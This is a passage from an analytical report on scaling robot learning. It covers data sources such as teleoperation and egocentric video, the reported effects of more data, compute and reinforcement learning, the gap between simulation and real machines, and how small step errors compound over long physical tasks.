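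| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, later training | Xiaomi's own robots | 7,200 | 0.8 |

Adding these hours together would not be very useful, because motorway driving data doesn't help a robot learn to fold a shirt, and most of the collections are private.

### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation dataset he knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

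The first half of the calculation works as a rough comparison. Reading non-stop for 100,000 years at 250 words a minute would cover about 13 trillion words, which is about the size of a large language model's training set. The internet is larger, although The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) quotes Goldberg describing that amount as the size of the internet. The stock of text estimated by Epoch AI would take well over a million years to read.

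The 100,000-year figure doesn't predict how long collection will take, because the rate of collection can change and already has. Generalist had 57 years of recordings by April 2026, eight months after Goldberg's article appeared, which reduces the ratio from 100,000 to about 1,750. The two datasets are not equivalent, since Goldberg counted hours of people driving robots and Generalist's data come largely from people using their own hands. Half a million people working full time could record 100,000 years of data, or 877 million hours, in a year. Collectors rarely publish their prices, but if an hour cost $20 in wages and equipment, an illustrative guess, the total would be about $18 billion. By coincidence, 877 million hours is also close to the amount needed, on Xiaomi's trend, to cut failures in unfamiliar rooms to 1 percent.

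Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes Sergey Levine of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, who suggests that the datasets used for multimodal training may be a better comparison for robot data. Reading time is an odd unit for physical skill. An hour of reading covers 15,000 words that hardly ever repeat, while an hour of robot data may show the same towel twenty times, so counting hours may understate the gap between text and robot data. But a policy built on a pretrained backbone doesn't need robot data to learn what a towel is.

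Nobody knows how many hours of data a general-purpose robot would need. Goldberg told The Robot Report that it would probably need more data than language models do, because physical skills are more complex. Narrow skills can require very little data. Lin and colleagues collected the data for two tasks in one afternoon.

Despite his headline number, Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only the timing. He advises combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as motion planning based on geometry and physics, so that robots become useful enough to sell and can collect data while they work. He has a stake in this advice because he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which takes this approach.

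### Where demonstrations come from

In teleoperation, the robot's own cameras and joints supply the recording. The main advantage, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026), is that the robot can make every recorded movement. The main drawback is expense, because each stream of data occupies a robot and a person. Eight hours of work yields at most eight hours of data, and Potter understands that only a fraction of it is useful. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. Xiaomi's researchers add that the data tends to be repetitive and to come from a narrow range of tasks and places.

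Lin's team and Xiaomi collected data with hand-held grippers, which require no robot and let the operator feel resistance through the handle. But the recordings contain no robot joint data, so Xiaomi's model needed further training on robot data before it could control an arm. They also show only what two rigid fingers can do. Labelling has become a minor cost, since *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a system that captioned all 100,000 hours in roughly two weeks.

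Egocentric video, recorded from a person's own viewpoint, needs only a head-worn camera. People can wear one while doing their ordinary jobs, and the video shows all five fingers. But it records no robot actions or forces, and software has to estimate the positions of the hands and fingers, with errors whenever an object hides them. For *EgoDex*, Hoque and colleagues at Apple used a headset whose calibrated cameras track every joint of each hand. This gives cleaner data but limits the scale. The dataset has 829 hours of video covering 194 tabletop tasks. Much of the egocentric video collected for a project can also be discarded before training. One research group kept about 1,850 of roughly 18,000 hours after selection and filtering.

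Working robots and vehicles produce data as a by-product of a service that customers pay for. The recordings include the machines' actual commands, wear and mistakes. Goldberg reports that Ambi's machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and that people step in to help, as Waymo's remote operators do when a car encounters an ambiguous situation. However, these recordings lack variety. Factories run thousands of robots around the clock, but a robot that welds the same seam all day adds almost no new information after the first hour. General-purpose robots would generate varied data, but someone would have to build them first. Goldberg hopes to reach that point by moving from one skill to a related one, as Ambi did from sorting packages to stacking them.

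Ordinary online video would be the largest source of all. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, some 600 times as much as Generalist's collection. He doubts its value, because turning flat images into exact finger movements is extremely difficult and small errors ruin a grasp. Two studies from 2026 tested that doubt on egocentric video, where the hands are at least usually in view. (Simulated experience avoids the problem of measurement altogether but has faults of its own.)

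### What more egocentric video buys

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a VLA model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 or 20,000 hours of egocentric video. The full collection covers 9,869 scenes, including flower shops, bakeries and electronics repair shops. Software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand, and the team converted these into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The model learned to predict the wrist's movement and these joint angles.

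The team then trained each model briefly on robot demonstrations of five tasks, usually 100 demonstrations per task, and tested it on a two-armed robot. The robot had to roll up a shirt, separate one card from a deck and file it, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew bottle caps, and move liquid between tubes with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

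These results count against Goldberg's view that video is too imprecise to be useful, because more hand-position estimates helped even though they were noisy. The shortfall from a perfect score fell from 0.70 to 0.29 as the hours grew twentyfold, giving an exponent of about 0.29. Xiaomi's results in unfamiliar rooms gave an exponent of 0.30, with a different robot and a different kind of recording. Both exponents imply that halving the shortfall takes about ten times the hours. Two endpoints can't establish a law, and the two teams scored their robots differently, so the close match may be luck.

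Each doubling of the data added roughly a tenth of the full score but needed twice as many new hours as the doubling before, so the gain from each added hour fell. Zheng and colleagues report no evidence of diminishing returns, which is fair only if returns are measured per doubling.

The paper's fitted law for prediction error is L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, where D is given as the number of hours. It fits the five points almost perfectly, but it turns negative at around 3,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. D may actually be in thousands of hours. Even then, the formula reaches zero at a finite amount of data, so it can't hold indefinitely.

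A little matching data from the robot made the video far more useful. The team added a training stage with about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with the same camera positions. After that, with just one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot folded a shirt in 88 percent of attempts and unscrewed water bottles in 55 percent. Models failed if their training left out either the large video collection or the matching stage.

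In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of how much human video adds when a model already has robot data. Every run used about 350 hours of robot recordings and the same number of training steps, while the amount of human video varied from 1 to 100 percent of about 1,850 hours. They compared a VLA model with a *world-action model*, which predicts future video and the robot's actions together.

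| Change when human video grows from 1 to 100 percent | VLA model | World-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist position, real robot recordings | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Error in wrist position, simulated kitchens | −14.6% | −9.6% |
| Error in wrist rotation and finger position | No consistent fall | No consistent fall |
| Success in simulated kitchens | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

Using 100 times as much video therefore reduced the most consistent error measure by at most a fifth. Success rates rose for both models, which is encouraging, but each rate comes from 240 trials, and chance alone could produce a difference of five or six percentage points. Fine finger control, the main attraction of human video over gripper data, did not improve.

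Yuan and colleagues suspect two causes. Errors in the estimated hand positions may hide small finger movements but not large arm movements. Human and robot hands also need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. So Goldberg's worry about precision seems right for fingers but too pessimistic for arms.

In *EgoScale*, a model pretrained on wrist movement alone did badly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too soon. One possible reason fingers mattered more there than in *EgoStudy* is that the two teams described the hand differently. *EgoStudy* used fingertip positions, which Zheng and colleagues found less reliable than joint angles for the same kind of work. *EgoScale* also had over ten times as much video, and its models saw no robot data during pretraining, so they had more to learn from the video. A forecaster shouldn't assume that a company that already owns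 thousands of hours of robot data would see the same gain as *EgoScale*.

The gains also depend on the type of model. The world-action model usually had the lower error, but the VLA model improved more as video was added to the mix. Doubling the VLA model's backbone from 4 to 8 billion parameters did not change the trend. Replacing the world-action model's 14-billion-parameter video backbone with a weaker 5-billion-parameter one removed most of the benefit of adding human video. Yuan and colleagues think that a model that also predicts images must represent how human and robot hands differ in appearance, while one that predicts only actions does not need to.

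Variety again mattered more than volume. Models whose human video came only from *EgoDex* had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of models with a similar amount of human video from several sources. This gap is far larger than the effect of a hundredfold increase in hours, but the paper warns that a difference in robot data contributed to it, so variety may explain only part of the gap.

### What the recordings leave out

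Rodney Brooks, who has built robots at MIT and at several companies, thinks developers are collecting the wrong data to teach robots dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human dexterity depends on touch and force, which video doesn't capture and teleoperation captures only crudely.

His argument begins with machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language, which all relied on signals that engineers had already put into a suitable form. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Touch has no such history, because people have never had a technology for recording a sensation and playing it back to someone else.

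He then describes how much information about touch is missing. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long.

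Brooks is making a claim about E, the irreducible loss in the scaling formula. Suppose a person tightens their grip because a glass has begun to slip. If the video doesn't show the slip, a model trained on it can't predict the change of grip. More hours of the same kind of video would shrink B/D^β but not this part of the error, whereas recording touch as well would lower E.

The evidence so far suggests that this floor is lower than Brooks implies. The robot in *EgoScale* had three cameras and joint-position readings but no touch input, and it still learned to separate a single card from a deck and push the plunger of a syringe. Two of the cameras were on its wrists, facing the palms, so it could see some of what a person would feel. The numbed woman also lit her match eventually, although she could still feel with the rest of her hand.

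But an average score of 0.71 with partial credit is far below what a factory would accept. Finger error did not improve in *EgoStudy*, which is what Brooks would predict, though noisy labels could equally explain it. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory that works on hand-held data collection, also considers tasks that involve several steps and careful use of force to be well beyond what VLA models can do reliably. Brooks seems right that touch matters but wrong, or at least premature, in suggesting that little can be learned without it. He has a financial interest in this view because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors, though those makers have a much larger stake in the opposite view.

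Researchers have started to record the missing touch data. Brooks describes a glove from an MIT group with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers, whose touch sensors record each contact, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. *Ego2Real* (2026) uses first-person demonstrations that combine vision and touch to teach two-handed manipulation.

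One could test Brooks's claim directly by training models on growing amounts of the same demonstrations, with and without the touch signal. If he is right, the two sets of models will plateau at different levels of performance. If the gap closes as the data grow, cameras are enough. If robots also need touch and video recorded at the same moments, like the networks that learned only from matched pairs of digits, existing video without touch data is less valuable than its size suggests.

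### Is compute or data the limit now?

Developers train robot models with far less compute than they could. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had handled real objects. By August 2025, the trend for the largest of them had reached about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 1 percent of the trend for the largest AI models of any kind. Training compute for robot models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2018 and compute for the largest models about fivefold, so robotics was not catching up.

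Even the 1 percent figure is too high for robot training alone, because it includes the compute used to pretrain the backbone on text and images. The most compute Epoch AI found for robot training itself was about 10²³ FLOP, for NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, which relied partly on synthetic and simulated data. The largest AI training run on the same list used 5,000 times as much.

Many of the strongest robot models come from labs that also train the largest language models. Epoch AI infers that these labs lack a good way to use more compute on robots, probably because data is scarce and hardware is limited. Robot hands are part of the hardware problem, since Brooks knows of no jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

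In scaling experiments, data affected Xiaomi's action error more than model size did, and the *EgoScale* models trained on the least video began to overfit. The evidence isn't conclusive, because larger models did help Xiaomi's robot in unfamiliar rooms. But for most groups, a tenfold increase in varied recordings would probably help more today than a tenfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI's estimates are over a year old and leave out many models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, whose compute it could not estimate precisely enough. Total compute for robot models has probably risen since then, if only because some teams now start from much larger backbones, as in *ScaleVLA*. Compute used for training on physical data may have changed less, as *RoboJEPA*'s largest run used about the same amount as the 2025 maximum.

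Progress can come suddenly when data is scarce but compute is plentiful, because a laboratory that gets ten times as many useful recordings can train a larger model on them without waiting for new computers. Epoch AI calls this spare compute a compute overhang and expects that it could speed up progress if the other constraints ease. A forecaster who extended the slow recent trend in robot performance would miss such a jump. The warning sign would be a rise in the hours and variety of recordings, well before any change in the amount of compute.

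## Learning by trial and error in simulation and on real machines

A recording of someone folding a shirt contains a fixed amount of data, no matter how much compute is spent on it. Reinforcement learning avoids this limit because the policy produces its own training data by attempting the task.

In a common version, a policy attempts the same task many times. A program or a person scores each attempt, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely, and the improved policy tries again.

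Learning by trial and error may change the scaling curve for two reasons. In Chinchilla's formula, D is a fixed stock of examples, but here the examples change as the policy improves. A poor policy mostly collects failed attempts, but as it improves, it reaches later stages of the task and can learn from those. A score also replaces the loss, and it carries much less information. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit, even after minutes of movement. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the policy learns nothing from them. Developers therefore usually start with imitation, so that the policy succeeds at least occasionally.

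### The real-time limit

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a laundry test in which a robot has up to 200 seconds to fetch, flatten and fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts. A robot working around the clock could make 86,400/200 = 432 such 200-second attempts a day. M robots would need K·t/(86,400·M) days to make a total of K attempts of t seconds each.

*RoMA* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a recent simulation study, gives a realistic value for K. It started with a policy trained by imitation and added 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 2,816 simulated attempts per round, or 56,320 in all. At 200 seconds per attempt, one real robot would need 130 days to make that many, and a fleet of 100 would need 31 hours. Neither figure includes the time to unfold the shirts between attempts.

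This formula does not include training compute, so faster chips would not shorten the wait. Extra robots help only up to a point, because the policy can improve only after each round finishes. Even with a separate robot for every attempt, 20 rounds would take over an hour.

Learning from scratch takes far more experience. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used 2 trillion simulation steps to train simulated robots to walk. If each step represents a fiftieth of a second, a common interval in robot control, that is nearly 1,270 years of walking. The simulation took about five days on 160 graphics processors. Collecting the same amount of experience in five days on real machines would take more than 90,000 robots that never stopped or broke.

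Simulators achieve this speed by running thousands of copies of a scene at once, so more compute produces more experience in the same time. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) reports that a simulated four-legged robot scored higher with about 8,000 copies than with the standard setup, and in much less time.

### Finding a measure that scales smoothly

Game scores are hard to extrapolate because they can jump even when learning is steady. In StarPilot, a spaceship shooting game, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 points, but only slightly more to score 15 or 20.

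Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, got around this by measuring performance in units of compute. They trained models of many sizes and defined a policy's *intrinsic performance*, I, as the least compute with which a model of any size reaches the same average score. If the cheapest way to score 15 takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, every policy that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶. With N for parameters and S for steps of experience, their results fit this formula:

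I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S

The other symbols are positive constants. The team found that training runs of every model size follow the formula, after an early period that it left out. The straight line between I and training compute for the best model at each budget follows from the definition of I, which equals training compute for those models.

Robot experience is hard to collect, so it matters how much practice a larger model can save. In the hard version of StarPilot, the formula predicts that an infinitely large model would need about half as many steps as the largest model tested to reach the same score. A bigger model can therefore replace some practice, but not much. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, the number of steps needed rose roughly linearly with how far back the algorithm had to look to credit a reward to earlier actions. A robot that learns whether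 it succeeded only at the end of a ten-minute job may therefore need much more practice than one that finds out within seconds.

Forecasters can't use intrinsic performance to predict what score ten times the compute will achieve. In CoinRun, where the player either reaches a coin or doesn't, the ratio of failures to successes was a more useful measure. It fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.40 on the easy setting and 0.48 on the hard one. Halving the ratio therefore takes about four to six times the compute, which would be excellent if a robot could match it.

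Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a more general measure in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). They ran different policies on the same 1,024 game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and converted the win rates to Elo ratings, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in the survival game Craftax, which means that the policy with ten times the compute wins on about four levels in five.

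A fit to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted the Elo ratings at 10¹⁸ FLOP well. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the ratings in both games were about 80 points below the prediction, roughly a third of what a tenfold increase in compute normally adds. That is still a good forecast over a hundredfold range, and average scores extrapolated much worse. But Elo only compares policies with one another, so a robot could beat last year's model on four tasks in five and still fail too often to be useful.

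The smooth trend also had an exception in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and won again at 10¹⁵. Around the middle budget, the policies were learning to enter a dungeon and losing fighting skills they had learned earlier. The team suspects that replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model did better because it saw more data for the same compute. They doubt that one scaling law covers every environment.

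### Curves with a ceiling

Language models provide the largest controlled study of reinforcement learning compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time, mostly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The share of held-out problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

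R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. For the team's best recipe, B was about 2, so a model needs nine times the compute to go from 10 to 90 percent of its possible gain.

Near the ceiling, the remaining gap shrinks as C^(−B), so the top of the S-curve is a power law plus a constant, much like Chinchilla's but steeper. With B equal to 2, halving this gap takes only 1.4 times the compute, compared with 49 times for the reducible loss on text. Reinforcement learning of this kind improves quickly and then levels off, so the position of the ceiling matters more than the slope.

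| Change to the recipe | Effect on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different loss function | Higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Longer answers, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Generating answers continuously during training | Mainly faster progress |
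| A different way of normalising rewards | Little change in the ceiling |

The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. But the first two effects depend on the rest of the recipe. After combining all the improvements, the team reversed them one at a time, and most of the resulting models had similar ceilings.

The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. But earlier data may not be enough to predict the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a line that rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly. Extrapolations were reliable to about twice the compute in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning.

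Robots may follow a similar curve, since a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, but nobody has measured one on a real robot over a comparable range of compute. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to trial and error, because a program can check the answer and a failed attempt doesn't break anything.

### More bodies and more worlds

Most of these curves describe training in a single environment. Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, an essay published the same day as Hilton's paper, argued that this kind of scaling was not what mattered and called for algorithms that benefit from many environments at once. Two later studies tested versions of that idea.

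Ai's team varied the robot's body, generating 1,012 simulated humanoid, four-legged and six-legged robots that differed in limb length, number of knees and range of joint movement. They used reinforcement learning to train an expert walker for each body. They then trained a single policy to imitate the experts for up to 817 bodies and tested it on bodies it had never controlled.

Within each class, going from 5 to 100 percent of the training bodies could double the total reward. Performance levelled off at around 100 bodies for four-legged and six-legged robots but was still rising for humanoids, which fall over more easily. With only 5 percent of the bodies, recording more walking soon stopped helping. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with rooms and objects. Ai and colleagues fitted no formula, and all their simulated robots walked on flat ground, so their results are better evidence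 that variety helps than that performance follows a particular law.

Hu's team instead varied the number of simulated scenes used for training. A coding agent using GPT-6 Astra wrote 5,000 scenes, each with a program to check whether the robot had succeeded. The team trained a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, first on the agent's successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning. As the number of scenes grew from 100 to 5,000, success on unfamiliar tasks in a different simulator rose from 11 to 56 percent. The fitted curve is again S-shaped, though four data points are too few to determine where success would level off.

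Reinforcement learning contributed little of that improvement. It raised success from 47 to 63 percent in the training scenes, but only from 53.3 to 56.1 percent in the unfamiliar simulator. *RoMA* therefore supports the claim that compute can produce useful variety much more strongly than the claim that more trial and error will produce a general-purpose robot.

### What simulators get wrong

The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a policy moves from a simulator to a real machine. An arm moving through empty air is fairly easy to simulate. Contact is harder, because the forces change abruptly when surfaces meet and depend on friction, softness and the exact shape of both objects. Real motors also respond with delays and wear out, and cameras pick up glare and shadows that the simulator may omit.

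The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction, weight and lighting during training so that reality resembles one more variation. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that changing these properties from frame to frame worked better than changing them once per attempt, and that more realistic simulation also helped.

Walking policies transfer well from simulation to real robots. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the start-up Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and ran it unchanged on a real robot. Ai's policy controlled two real robots it had not trained on. The four-legged one walked on grass, cobblestones and gravel, and limped stably when the team restricted one knee. The humanoid walked on a flat laboratory floor, but less well. Walking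 probably transfers well because a robot can correct a slightly misplaced foot at the next step.

A gripper often gets only one attempt. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) reports tests in which the table was 6 millimetres higher than expected. A rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7 percent of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3 percent. A flexible gripper running the same policy lifted it in 63.3 percent and triggered a safety stop in 16.7 percent. The flexible gripper made up for some of the simulator's errors without extra training.

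Simulation can still beat a small set of real demonstrations when the surroundings change. *SimVLA* (2026) describes a mobile robot policy that learned its tasks entirely in simulation and completed 54.4 percent of the work on average across three real places, with similar results in each. π0.5, further trained on 200 real demonstrations per task, completed 67.8 percent in the mock kitchen it had trained for, but 21.3 percent in a pantry and 29 percent in a real home. The simulation-trained policy did much worse without pretraining, so simulation supplemented the pretraining data rather than replacing it.

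Robot models that improve in simulation may improve less on real robots. *VLaRL* (2026) takes an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model and adds a small correcting policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. This raised success on real robots in all eight combinations of task and model. But one model improved only slightly at stacking real cups, and differences between simulated and real contact are a likely cause.

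*RoMA* succeeded in 23 of 30 trials on a real arm without any real robot data. The tasks included lowering a roll of tape over a can with only millimetres of clearance. It did worse on the hard tasks, succeeding in 7 of 12 trials, and Hu and colleagues list contact, grasp geometry and long tasks among its remaining weaknesses. It also takes nearly five seconds to choose each short set of movements, which is too slow for catching objects.

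### Practice on real robots

Practising on the real machine avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but the robot can again practise only in real time. Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence made this practical by starting from a VLA model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Training marks an action as good if it leaves the robot closer to finishing than that network predicted. The VLA model learns from both good and bad actions, along with their marks, and is then prompted to produce good ones when it controls the robot.

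On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Experts sometimes took over to correct large mistakes, so the robot did not learn entirely on its own.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) gives exact success rates on a real robot, before and after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model:

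| Task | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22% | 68% |
| Duck | 95% | 100% |
| Push-T | 23% | 49% |
| Cup | 33% | 83% |
| Average | 43% | 75% |

A learned world model can also generate synthetic attempts to train on. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) raised a VLA model's real-world success rate by 39.2 percentage points, and they attribute 11.6 of those points to synthetic attempts. They first had to improve the world model with data from real attempts, because existing world models are trained mostly on successful demonstrations and predict failures and delicate contact poorly.

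Several teams have found these large improvements, but they compared performance only before and after training, which doesn't show how it changes with the amount of practice. At Xiaomi's rate, halving failures by imitation takes ten times as many recordings. A round of practice can also halve failures, but nobody has shown how much more practice it would take to halve them again.

### Vedder's forecast

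The roboticist Kyle Vedder expects robot learning to repeat the history of language models. His *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026) divides that history into three stages: imitating ever more web text, imitating carefully chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which he says now uses most of the training compute. He places robotics between the first two.

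He argues for the last stage because policies trained by imitation still make too many mistakes, and people can't correct the robot on every new task. Practice on a real robot is slow, so he has "a high degree of confidence" that the winning method will be to copy real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, train the policy there, and return it to the real robot.

In results so far, reinforcement learning has made real robots more reliable, and its gains in simulation can be very large. *VLA-Precision* (2026) cites one system that improved from 17.1 to 91.7 percent on a set of long simulated tasks. Companies are also building tools for this kind of training. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) announces that the company has acquired SceniX, which turns real robots and scenes into simulations for training and testing.

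The benefit of copying real scenes is much less certain. *RoMA*'s scenes were invented, so its success doesn't show that copies of real kitchens would work better. A scan can capture the shape of a drawer but not how much it sticks. *World-Gymnast* (2026) argues for the rival approach, in which the policy practises inside a video model trained on real recordings. Such a model could learn from those recordings how much a drawer sticks, though *VLAW* shows that current models also get contact wrong. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches with the same amounts of compute and real data.

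Vedder is probably right that imitation alone won't make robots reliable. His confidence in conventional simulators seems premature for tasks that depend on delicate contact, but more reasonable for walking and simple rearrangement.

### Trading compute for experience

If simulation works well enough, the amount of experience grows with compute instead of with the number of robots and operators. A developer with ten times the compute can then generate roughly ten times the practice, which moves the plateau caused by a fixed dataset. When a coding agent also writes the scenes and success checks, as in *RoMA*, more compute can make the practice more varied too.

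The simulator's errors then limit further progress. Suppose a policy fails 2 percent of the time in simulation and 25 percent of the time on a real robot. A hundred times more practice in the same simulator could nearly eliminate the simulated failures but leave most of the real ones. Reducing those would take more accurate simulated physics, more forgiving hardware or some real data. *VLA-Precision* cites a method that added real demonstrations to simulated reinforcement learning and raised real-world success by 20 and 24 percent on two models. A modest amount of real data may therefore make a lot of simulated practice more useful, but it is unknown how much simulated practice a given amount of real data is worth.

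A sufficiently accurate simulator would let laboratories use their spare computing power immediately, without waiting for people to record another million hours of demonstrations.

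## From lower prediction error to completed physical tasks

More recordings and more simulated practice can both lower a policy's error. But customers pay for folded shirts and packed boxes, so forecasters also need to know how error relates to finished jobs. That relation is irregular even for language models, and controlling a physical body adds further complications.

### Smooth loss and sudden scores in language models

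A language model's loss is an average over many tokens, while most tests score a whole answer as right or wrong, so steady improvement on individual tokens can look like a sudden jump in test scores. For example, suppose a model solves addition problems with five-digit answers. If it gets each digit right 60 percent of the time, independently, it gets 8 percent of the answers right. At 90 percent per digit, it gets 59 percent right.

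*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and others that many sudden jumps in ability are artefacts of this kind of marking and disappear under a smoother measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* works through an extreme case in which a score rises evenly with the logarithm of scale, but the test reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1.

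Smoother measures don't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct answers on two sets of exam questions. That probability also rose sharply only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure, so at some scales, whether a model acquires the skill may depend on its random starting point.

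The choice of test data also matters. Lourie and colleagues, who found predictable scaling on only 39 percent of language tasks, also compared models trained on two collections of web text. On a set of conversational questions, which collection seemed better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range. Most robot studies also cover narrow ranges, so a missing trend in robotics is weak evidence that no trend exists.

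### How small errors add up

One bad step can spoil a physical task, just as one wrong digit makes the answer to a many-digit sum wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
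| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row has a tenth as many step failures as the row above it. On a 100-step task, these equal proportional improvements raise the robot's success rate from near zero to 37 percent, then to 90 percent, then to 99 percent. A customer who tried the robot at the first two stages might report a breakthrough, although the error had been falling steadily.

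The jump may come slowly. If step failures fell with data as slowly as Xiaomi's failures in unfamiliar rooms did, with an exponent of 0.30, moving down one row would take about 2,000 times as many recordings.

Real steps are not independent, and this can help the robot. Suppose it notices a failed step and can retry once with the same chance of success. A step's success rate then rises from 99 to 99.99 percent, a hundredfold cut in errors, and the success rate of the 100-step task rises from 37 to 99 percent. But the robot can try again only after some failures, such as closing its gripper on air, and not after others, such as knocking over an open bottle. The second attempt may also fail for the same reason as the first, for example because glare still hides the handle.

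Errors can also breed further errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic result. Suppose a policy copies an expert and picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured in situations the expert would reach. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere no demonstration covers, and it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at step t of a T-step task then costs about T − t + 1 mistakes. Adding up the possibilities gives roughly

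ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

They prove that the copied policy's expected extra penalty is at most T²ε if the penalty per step is at most 1, and that on some tasks it does grow with the square of T. If ε is 0.001, a policy that gets lost in this way makes about 5 mistakes on average in 100 steps and 19 in 200. A policy that recovered at once would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

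*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the same growth in terms of data. With N demonstrations from an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is at most on the order of |S|T²/N, where |S| is the number of possible situations. If the shortfall is as large as this bound allows, doubling a task's length takes four times as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall the same. A forecaster who extends results from 30-second tasks to ten-minute ones could therefore badly underestimate the data required.

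### Corrections and action chunks

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy attempts the task, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The policy then trains on the original demonstrations and all the examples labeled so far. Repeating this cycle teaches the policy what to do after its own mistakes.

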